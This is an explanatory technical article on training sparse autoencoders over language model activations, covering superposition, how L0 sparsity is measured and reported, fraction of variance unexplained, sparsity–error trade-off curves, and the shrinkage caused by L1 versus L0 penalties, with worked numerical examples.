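# Measuring and controlling sparsity when training sparse autoencoders

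## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Its input is a list of numbers from one place inside the language model, and its output is an approximation of that list, made by adding together a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and "sparse" means that it uses only a few directions for each input.

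A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it holds a fixed-length list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small models, whose activation vectors had 512 and 1,024 entries. Most entries are hard to interpret individually. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one entry of the vector at the layer studied) that has no sensible label because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

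### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for such muddled neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model represents. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction in the space of activation vectors, and a token's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

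A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, so one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. When few features are active at once, the interference stays small, and a nonlinear step can filter most of it out.

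Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", so superposition in large language models is a working assumption, though a well-motivated one.

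If the assumption holds, interpreting an activation vector means working out which directions it combines and how strongly each contributes. This problem has more unknowns than equations, and Bricken and colleagues point out that it is solvable only because most of the unknowns are zero.

### The encoder and the decoder

Two equations define a sparse autoencoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, with x for the activation vector and x̂ for its reconstruction:

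f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each of the M hidden units. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with x, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. It then adds the unit's bias from b_enc to get the unit's pre-activation. The activation function σ determines from this whether the unit fires and with what value. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

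The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by its unit's value in f, sums the results, and adds a fixed bias b_dec, which is the output when no unit fires. Many implementations also subtract b_dec from x before encoding. Lieberum and colleagues train that way, then fold the subtraction into b_enc, which leaves the output unchanged.

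The dictionary width M is normally much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 units for their main analysis and used as many as 131,072 in other runs. The widest dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* have about a million units.

Early papers called these hidden units "features", the same word they used for the properties the language model represents. Using one word for both assumes that the units match real features, which still has to be tested. Lieberum and colleagues, and later Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, call the units "latents" instead. An autoencoder has latents by construction, but a latent may capture one of the language model's features cleanly, blend several, or capture none.

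### A small example by hand

This example uses an activation vector with two entries, x = (1.3, 1.5), and an autoencoder with three latents. Each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction, which is how Lieberum and colleagues start their training runs, and b_dec is zero. The encoder biases below are hand-picked.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Bias | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU |
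|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.3 | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Only latent 3 fires, so the autoencoder represents the two-number input with one activation, 1.98, and one direction, (0.6, 0.8). Their product is the reconstruction, (1.188, 1.584). Subtracting it from the original leaves (0.112, −0.084), and the sum of the squares gives a small reconstruction error of about 0.0125 + 0.0071 = 0.0196.

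### Why reconstruction alone is not enough

With biases of 0, 0 and −2 instead, latents 1 and 2 are active with values 1.3 and 1.5, latent 3 is inactive, and the reconstruction is exactly (1.3, 1.5), so the error is zero. This second autoencoder would score better than the first if training rewarded only reconstruction, but it is useless. Its two active latents just copy the two entries of x, so reading them is the same as reading neurons.

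Larochelle (2012) warned in the lecture slides *Autoencoders* that when the hidden layer is larger than the input, each hidden unit can copy an input component, with no guarantee of meaningful structure. With ReLU, copying each entry of the activation vector takes two latents, one for positive values and one for negative, so any dictionary at least twice as wide as the vector can copy it perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with and without a sparsity penalty by changing latents to edit a language model's answers to sentences like "Alice gave a snack to ___". The sparse dictionary needed fewer changes than principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, but the dictionary trained without the penalty showed no such advantage.

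Copying aside, more than one set of activations can often reconstruct the same input exactly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red made of only one third red lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. If at most two directions may be active, only the dark red remains possible.

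That limit also causes a vector that did come from salmon to be misread as dark red. A sparsity constraint gives the right answer only if the true combination was sparse enough to satisfy it.

### Adding the sparsity constraint

Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second grows as f becomes less sparse, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Suppose the penalty simply counts active latents and λ is 0.1. The one-latent solution above then has a loss of 0.0196 + 0.1 = 0.1196, which is lower than the copying solution's loss of 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. If λ is below 0.0196, the copying solution has the lower loss.

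Training can impose sparsity through a penalty in the loss or a rule in the activation function, σ. The penalty is on either the total size of the latent values (L1) or the number of non-zero ones (L0). In TopK, σ keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applies TopK to language models. Some designs, such as JumpReLU, use both methods. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and uses a penalty to control how many latents fire.

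Sparsity doesn't guarantee readable latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, because it would have a separate direction for every possible vector. The result would be maximally sparse but, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### Variance explained

A raw reconstruction error means little on its own, since it depends on how long the activation vectors happen to be. Papers usually divide it by the error of a trivial predictor that outputs the average activation vector, x̄, for every token. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

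FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − FVU

If the trivial predictor's average error is 2.0 and the autoencoder's is 0.4, the FVU is 0.2 and the autoencoder explains 80% of the variance. An FVU of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than predicting the average vector. FVU can exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, which makes the variance explained negative. Definitions vary slightly. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the residual x − x̂ as the numerator, so an error that is the same on every token doesn't count.

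A high score for variance explained can hide poor reconstruction. In some language models, a few enormous activation values put nearly all the variance along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on one such model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost exactly, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. For Qwen, the multiplier was roughly 890.

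Even an accurate measurement of variance explained is weak evidence that the latents match features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct width and the correct number of active latents. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, all four explained about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. This is a single, demanding synthetic set-up, but it shows that an autoencoder can explain about 70% of the variance while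 its dictionary is mostly wrong.

### A training run in outline

*Gemma Scope* is a good example of a full-scale run, because Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models and published the settings. They first ran text through the language model and saved the activation vectors from the chosen layer, except those for the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a sequence. Storing 8 billion vectors from one place in the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes.

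Next they shuffled the vectors in buckets of about a million, so that a batch doesn't consist of neighbouring tokens from the same document. They also divided every vector by one fixed number, chosen to make the average squared length 1. Without this rescaling, the same sparsity coefficient λ would be strict in one layer and negligible in another, because raw activation sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and the reconstruction error scales with them while the number of active latents does not.

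In each training step, the autoencoder reconstructs a batch of 4,096 vectors, the training program computes the average loss, and an optimiser called Adam adjusts all the weights and biases to lower it. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment, is 7 × 10⁻⁵ after a short warm-up. The program then rescales every decoder direction to length 1. The smallest dictionaries, with about 16,400 latents, trained on 4 billion tokens, or just under a million steps. Those with a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens.

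Research runs are often far smaller:

| Run | Dictionary width | Tokens of text | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | 16,400 to about 1 million | 4–16 billion | 4,096 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 73,728 or 131,072 | 500 million | 4,098 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Delisle and Tan | 4 × the activation vector's length | 5 million | 4,096 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each run by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so it is practical to train the same dictionary several times at different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues also did this, using far more computation, and released several versions for each place in the model.

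## Counting active latents per token

L0 is the standard measure of how sparse an autoencoder's output is. For one token with activation vector x, it is the number of non-zero entries in f(x), the list of latent values that the encoder produces:

L0(x) = number of latents i with f_i(x) ≠ 0

Papers usually report the average of this count over many tokens and call that L0 too. For instance, Lieberum and colleagues measure sparsity as the mean of L0(x) over the evaluation text. Below, "L0" alone means the average, and "per-token count" means the number for a single token.

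### The average as a sum of firing frequencies

Here are the latent values of a six-latent autoencoder on four tokens:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Firing frequency | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | sum: 3 |

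The counts add up to 12, so L0 is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The bottom row gives each latent's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is non-zero, and those six numbers also add up to 3.

This always happens. Let a_ti be 1 if latent i fires on token t and 0 if it doesn't, with T tokens and M latents. Then

L0 = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i a_ti = Σ_i [(1/T) Σ_t a_ti] = Σ_i p_i

where p_i is the firing frequency of latent i. The only step is to add up the table by columns instead of rows. The identity therefore holds for any autoencoder on any text, whether or not the latents fire independently of one another. It is also a handy test of evaluation code: if the average count and the summed frequencies disagree, the two calculations used different tokens or different definitions of "active".

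Dividing both sides by M gives the mean firing frequency, L0/M. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on 100/32,768 = 0.31% of tokens. If L0 stays fixed while the dictionary grows, the average latent must fire less often. Lieberum and colleagues plotted firing frequencies for autoencoders with 16,384 to 524,288 latents, all with an L0 of about 50, and most latents shifted towards lower frequencies as width increased. The identity sets the mean frequency at each width, from 0.31% for the narrowest autoencoder to 0.0095% for the widest, so the shift alone is not evidence that wider dictionaries find more specific features.

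The same sum works for the underlying features when they are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known features, each with a set probability of being present. On average, 34 features are present in each vector. This is the true L0, which nobody knows for a real language model.

### Spread between tokens

In the table, the mean is 3 but the median is 2.5, because token D raises the mean. An autoencoder that used exactly three latents on every token would have the same L0.

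The activation function in a TopK autoencoder keeps k latents active on every token, so the count does not vary from token to token. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say they would ideally constrain only the average.

A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) plotted the number of active latents per token for one such autoencoder. Some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. A separate peak at the low end came from the start-of-sequence token, which carries little information.

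Bussmann and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign that a fixed count is too restrictive. BatchTopK also reconstructed better than TopK at the same average number of active latents, so letting the count vary seems to be useful. But a token with 80 active latents may not have more of the language model's features present than a token with 20, because an autoencoder may also use extra latents on a token that its dictionary fits badly.

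For someone who reads latents by hand, the spread of the per-token count matters as much as the mean. A token with 80 active latents gives them 80 latents to inspect, even if the mean L0 is 32. The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the count take no extra compute and are worth reporting alongside the mean.

### Which latents supply the count

A few very frequent latents can account for a good part of L0. In the dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 100, if 20 latents fire on half of all tokens, the identity gives their contribution as 20 × 0.5 = 10. These 0.06% of the latents contribute a tenth of L0, and the other 32,748 contribute the remaining 90, at a mean frequency of 0.27%.

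Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They studied *Gemma Scope* autoencoders with about 16,400 latents, trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. At layer 25, near the end of the model, 21 dense latents raise or lower the odds of next tokens starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 in total. Since each fires on more than 10% of tokens, together they contribute at least 10 active latents per token on average, despite being only about 0.6% of the dictionary.

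Two autoencoders with an L0 of 50 may therefore use quite different numbers of latents for a token's specific content. Reporting L0 separately for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and for the rest shows this difference.

Latents that never fire add nothing to L0. With an L0 of 100 and a width of 32,768, half the latents could be dead, in which case the live half would have a mean firing frequency of 0.61% instead of 0.31%.

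### Measuring L0 on real text

Several choices in the measurement can shift L0 by enough to spoil a comparison between two autoencoders.

L0 should be measured on text that the autoencoder did not see in training, and the source of that text should be reported. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on the same kind of text they trained on, which is a sensible default, but results can differ on other text. When they inserted reconstructions into the language model, its predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They did not publish L0 for each type of text, but an autoencoder that fits some text badly could easily have a different L0 on it.

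The number of tokens needed depends on what is being measured. If the per-token count has a standard deviation of 20, then 10,000 independent tokens give the average to within about ±0.4 with 95% confidence. But neighbouring tokens are far from independent. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a latent that fires at more than 50 positions in one sequence and at none in another. Ten thousand tokens therefore give a much better estimate if they come from several hundred documents rather than ten. The main evaluation by Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, which is plenty for estimating an average.

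A sample of 2.1 million tokens can be too small to estimate how often an individual latent fires. A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire about twice in that sample on average, and even if its firings were independent, it would have a 12% chance of not firing at all. Lieberum and colleagues used 20,000 sequences, about 20 million tokens, for their frequency histograms. Sun and colleagues used 100 million for the autoencoders they trained themselves.

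Start-of-sequence and padding tokens need to be handled separately from real tokens. Padding tokens extend short texts to a common length. Suppose real tokens have 60 active latents on average, padding tokens have one, and 40% of the positions are padding. The reported L0 would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 1 = 36.4, which is far from the average for either group.

Including special tokens can also inflate the average. Some have activation vectors with much larger norms than those of ordinary tokens, and if the autoencoder never trained on them, they may push many pre-activations above zero. If a start-of-sequence token activated 3,000 latents, it would add about 47 to the average in sequences of 64 tokens, the length Gao and colleagues used, but only about 3 in sequences of 1,024. Lieberum and colleagues exclude special tokens from all their averages. Reporting their counts separately is better still,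 because it makes unusual counts visible.

L0 should be measured with the activation function that will be used after training, because the same weights can give many values of L0. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents that TopK autoencoders kept at test time. Keeping slightly more than the training k lowered the reconstruction error, while keeping many more raised it substantially. They also replaced TopK with a fixed threshold. This gave the same error as TopK at the same L0 when L0 was below the training k, and a higher error when L0 was above it. BatchTopK autoencoders normally switch to a fixed threshold after training, so the k in a training configuration is only a target, and researchers still have to measure L0 on the finished autoencoder.

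Finally, a reported L0 should come with the cut-off used to count a latent as active. Bussmann and colleagues count a latent as active if its value is above zero, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With a plain ReLU, this means a latent at 0.0001 counts as much as a latent at 10. In the table above, counting only values greater than 0.5 would reduce L0 from 3 to 1.75. Anyone who uses a higher cut-off should also set the smaller values to zero before computing the reconstruction error, so that the L0 and the error are measured on the same autoencoder.

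Any cut-off also makes the count slightly noisy. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured how long the 1,000 most widely active latents in each layer stay on. For a typical latent, 5–11% of its runs were followed by a gap of exactly one token before it came back on. The paper notes that a threshold or a top-k rule can cause such gaps, because a barely active latent may miss the cut on one token. So when a token has a count of 40, other latents may still be weakly active below the cut-off. Numerical precision seems to matter less. Lieberum and colleagues repeated their evaluation with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers and found a negligible effect on their curves of L0 against prediction loss.

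### Position and type of token

There is little direct evidence on whether L0 is systematically higher late in a text, or higher on nouns than on commas. The clearest case is the low count of active latents on start-of-sequence tokens in the BatchTopK histogram, but those tokens are markers rather than words.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error, rather than L0, varies with position in the text. The error was close to zero on the first few tokens and rose quickly. For attention outputs, which carry information from earlier tokens, it was almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, which are computed separately for each token, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. These measurements don't show how L0 changes with position, because error can rise while the count rises, falls or stays the same. Early tokens plausibly need fewer latents, since they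 have little context behind them.

Some individual latents depend on position. Sun and colleagues compared dense latents' directions with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input, using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They found groups of latents that track each distance. They also found latents in early layers whose firing they could predict fairly well from whether the token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

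Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one pair that Sun and colleagues show, one latent fires on words that carry a lot of meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". When one switches off and the other switches on, different latents are active but the count stays the same, so L0 doesn't necessarily vary with word type.

Position and word type are also easy to confuse. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used template sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". Several latents fired on "I" and so looked like pronoun latents, but when "1." came before the sentence, they all fired on the number instead. They had been responding to the first token, whatever it was. Comparisons of L0 between word types should therefore hold position fixed, or at least leave out the opening tokens.

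### L1 as a measurement

L1, the total size of a token's latent values, appears in many training logs because it serves as a penalty, but it doesn't measure how many latents are active. In the table, tokens A and C both have an L1 of 3.0, but A has two active latents and C has one. Tokens B and D both have an L1 of 4.0, with three active latents for B and six for D.

L1 also depends on the scale of the latent values. Multiplying every decoder direction by 10 and dividing every latent value by 10 leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged but reduces L1 to a tenth. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. both prevent this during training by holding the decoder directions at a fixed length. Even then, L1 isn't comparable between layers, because latent values scale with the activation vectors.

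A falling L1 in a training log can therefore mean either that latents are switching off or that the same latents are staying on with smaller values, and only L0 can distinguish the two.

L0 has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't account for the size of the values. A compromise is (L1/L2)², where L2 is the square root of the sum of squared values. It equals the number of active latents when they all have the same value, and it is smaller when a few dominate. It is 16/3.0 = 5.3 for token D and 16/6.5 = 2.5 for token B. Multiplying all the values by the same factor doesn't change it. Gao and colleagues use this ratio to estimate how many output words a single latent affects. It is also a reasonable supplement to L0 when many latent values are tiny.

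### Plotting L0 against reconstruction error

An L0 of 20 is easy to reach if the reconstruction can be poor, so papers nearly always report L0 together with a measure of error. The standard plot has L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, with one point per trained autoencoder. To get a curve, a researcher trains several autoencoders that differ only in the sparsity coefficient λ, or in k for TopK, and joins the points. The curve slopes downwards because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction. The best results are in the bottom left corner, where both L0 and error are low.

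The plot is useful because two individual autoencoders often can't be ranked. If method P gives an L0 of 40 with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.25, and method Q gives an L0 of 60 with an FVU of 0.22, P is sparser but Q is more accurate. Training P again with a weaker penalty might give an L0 of 90 with an FVU of 0.16. Gao and colleagues interpolate between such points with straight lines on logarithmic axes, where 60 is halfway between 40 and 90. P's estimated FVU at an L0 of 60 is therefore √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20, which is lower than Q's 0.22.

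Methods have to be compared at equal L0, because λ values are not comparable across different penalties. Bussmann and colleagues complain that an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU took the autoencoders nearest to the desired L0, and so compared ones with noticeably different sparsity.

Comparing methods at a single L0 is rarely enough. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared seven autoencoder designs and found clear gaps between their curves below an L0 of about 100. Most of the gaps shrank a great deal between 100 and 500. The paper recommends training each method at several settings with L0 between 20 and 200, because many other quality scores also vary with L0. A new method may look better on such a score only because it runs at a different sparsity.

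The curve also depends on which error measure is on the vertical axis. FVU compares the reconstruction with the original vector. The other common choice, delta loss, is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly similar for autoencoders at different places in the model, but delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They suggest this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single layer's output is only a small part of it. A delta loss curve for one place in the model therefore can't serve as a benchmark for another.

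Cunningham and colleagues looked in their early plots for a bend in the curve, a point beyond which extra latents help little, since it might mark the right number of latents. They found a smooth trade-off, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the vectors, though they added that confirming this would need many more experiments. The curve can therefore be used to rank methods, but not to choose the number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues call a good curve "necessary but not sufficient", and whether a better curve can go with a worse dictionary bears on the choice of L0.

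### One active latent

The trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error is least meaningful where it looks perfect. Two dimensions are enough to illustrate Gao and colleagues' limiting case, an unboundedly wide dictionary with one active latent per token. If M directions are spaced equally around a circle, any vector in the plane is within 180/M degrees of one of them, and the nearest latent alone can reconstruct it with a relative squared error of at most sin²(180°/M). The worst error is 15% with 8 directions and 0.1% with 100, while L0 stays at 1.

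The 100 latents do not capture any structure specific to the data. They would work equally well on any other set of vectors in the plane, and the index of the active latent is just the vector's angle, rounded. Gao and colleagues note that, in the limit of infinite width, a TopK autoencoder with their starting weights is already optimal before any training, when its directions are still random.

No real dictionary comes near this limit, because the number of directions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the length of the activation vector. But a milder form of the problem affects ordinary comparisons. At the same L0, a wider dictionary has more combinations of latents to choose from and can reach a lower error for that reason alone, so Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across widths. Curves on one plot should come from dictionaries of the same width, unless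 the plot is meant to show the effect of width.

The high end of the horizontal axis is no more informative than the low end, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the length of the activation vector. For GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders with 512 active latents had many very dense latents and did worse on their tests of latent quality.

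A low L0 means that the autoencoder describes the average token with few latents, which is necessary in practice for people to read the descriptions. It doesn't limit the error, since an autoencoder with every latent switched off has an L0 of 0. Even a low L0 and a low error together are not enough to establish that the latents match the language model's features, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

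## How L1 and L0 penalties differ

Researchers usually want a low L0, the number of active latents, but they trained most early sparse autoencoders with a penalty on L1, the total size of the latent values. Penalizing L1 gives different results from penalizing L0 even in the simplest case, where one latent reconstructs its part of an activation vector.

### The best value for one latent

Suppose a latent's decoder direction d has length 1, and let z be the dot product of d with the activation vector x. If the latent takes the value f, the reconstruction error is

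‖x − f d‖² = (z − f)² + a part that does not depend on f

so z is the ideal value, the one that gives the lowest error. Assume that z is positive, since latent values can't be negative.

With an L1 penalty, training minimises (z − f)² + λf. The slope of this expression is −2(z − f) + λ, which is zero at f = z − λ/2. When z is below λ/2, that value would be negative, and the best allowed value is 0. Hence

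f = max(0, z − λ/2)

With an L0 penalty, training minimises (z − f)² + λ·[f is non-zero], where the bracket equals 1 if the latent is on and 0 if it is off. An inactive latent costs z² in error. An active one costs λ whatever its value, so it may as well take the ideal value z and add no error. Switching on is cheaper when z² is greater than λ:

f = z if z > √λ, and 0 otherwise

Signal processing has names for these rules: soft thresholding for the L1 solution and hard thresholding for the L0 solution. Here they are for three latents at λ = 1, with decoder directions at right angles so that the latents don't affect one another:

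| Ideal value z | Value under L1 | Squared error | Value under L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | 3 active | 0.75 | 2 active | 0.36 |

The L0 solution uses fewer latents and has less than half the error. This comparison is slightly unfair because λ = 1 isn't equally strict under both penalties. But raising λ to 1.2 for L1, just enough to switch off the third latent, gives values of 2.4, 0.6 and 0. Both solutions then have two active latents, and the L1 error is 1.08, three times the L0 error.

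L1 does badly here because λ/2 is both the cut-off below which a latent is set to zero and the amount subtracted from every latent above it. Under L0, the cut-off can rise without changing the values that remain above it.

The thresholds depend on how the loss is written. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) prove the same two results in *AbsTopK* using a loss with half the squared error, so their thresholds are λ for L1 and √(2λ) for L0. Other code divides the squared error by the length of the activation vector, which multiplies the L1 threshold by that length. To interpret a λ from someone else's configuration, you therefore need to know how its loss is written.

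Zhu and colleagues also connect the penalties to activation functions. Starting with all latents at zero, they take one step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse solutions. The result has the form of an encoder, which is a linear function of x followed by a thresholding rule. The L1 rule is a ReLU with a lowered bias, and the L0 rule is JumpReLU, which leaves values above its threshold unchanged. A ReLU can't reproduce the L0 rule because its output rises continuously from zero. One step gives only an approximate answer when decoder directions overlap, as they do in any real dictionary, but it shows why the L0 penalty is usually used with a different activation function.

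### Why L1 came first

Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If a latent's value falls from 2.0 to 1.9, L1 falls by 0.1, but L0, the number of active latents, doesn't change. The gradient of the L0 penalty is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives the optimiser no direction to move in. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ for every active latent, whatever its value.

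L1 is also convex, so with a fixed dictionary, gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor local minimum of the loss. Minimising L0 directly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) give both reasons for using L1 instead in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The convexity argument is weaker than it sounds, though, because training changes the dictionary along with the latent values, and that joint problem isn't convex under either penalty.

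Statisticians already knew that substituting an L1 penalty for L0 causes shrinkage. They call regression with an L1 penalty the Lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", because it selects a few variables and shrinks their coefficients. One way to avoid the shrinkage is to train with an L0 penalty and use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the real gradient with an artificial one.

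### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Shrinkage is the systematic underestimation of latent values under an L1 penalty. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives it for a single feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength. The learned value is lower than the true strength by a constant amount, regardless of how often the feature occurs. So weak features lose the largest share of their value, and the weakest disappear altogether.

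They then trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Their loss divides the squared error by 512, and λ was 0.002, so by the one-latent formula every active latent should lose 0.002 × 512 ÷ 2 = 0.51. On average, the reconstructions were 0.84 to 0.89 times as long as the original vectors in the first five layers and 0.995 times as long in the last.

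A ratio below 1 isn't proof of shrinkage by itself. In the table above, the L0 solution (3, 1.2, 0) is 0.98 times as long as the original (3, 1.2, 0.6), though neither active latent has shrunk, because it leaves one component out. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure that allows for this:

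γ = average of ‖x̂‖² ÷ average of x̂ · x

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest error that any single rescaling can achieve. An autoencoder with no shrinkage has a γ of 1, even if its reconstructions are imperfect. For the solutions in the table, γ is 10.44/10.44 = 1 with the L0 penalty and 6.75/8.40 = 0.80 with the L1 penalty. γ depends only on averages that are easy to track, so a training program can log it throughout a run.

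Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a one-layer language model and found that γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose. They found the same on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-70m. Shrinkage is therefore worst in the sparsest autoencoders, which people most want to interpret.

Wright and Sharkey tried to repair their autoencoders after training. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, and gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor. They then trained the scaling factors and the decoder without a sparsity penalty. Reconstruction error fell by about 9%, and the reconstructions' damage to the language model's predictions, measured by perplexity, fell by 24%. When they trained only the scaling factors, these reductions were 6% and 16%. Training the encoder without the penalty was a mistake because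 it made far more latents active.

The repair also partly tested the theory. Weak latents needed the largest proportional corrections, as predicted. But frequent latents needed larger corrections than rare ones, although frequency shouldn't matter under the theory. Its single-feature model leaves out interference between features, so it probably shouldn't be used to calculate corrections for individual latents.

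### Weak latents left on

An autoencoder trained with L1 tends to keep many weakly active latents, because removing them also shrinks the true signal. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 3 when its feature is present, and up to 0.5 when it is absent, because other features overlap with its direction. With a bias of 0, a ReLU lets those false signals through, and each one adds to L0. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes them but also reduces the true signal from 3 to 2.5.

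*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this situation to motivate JumpReLU. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the false signals and leave the 3 unchanged. The dilemma comes partly from the ReLU, because raising its cut-off lowers every output. Changing the penalty from L1 to L0 while keeping the ReLU would therefore solve only part of the problem.

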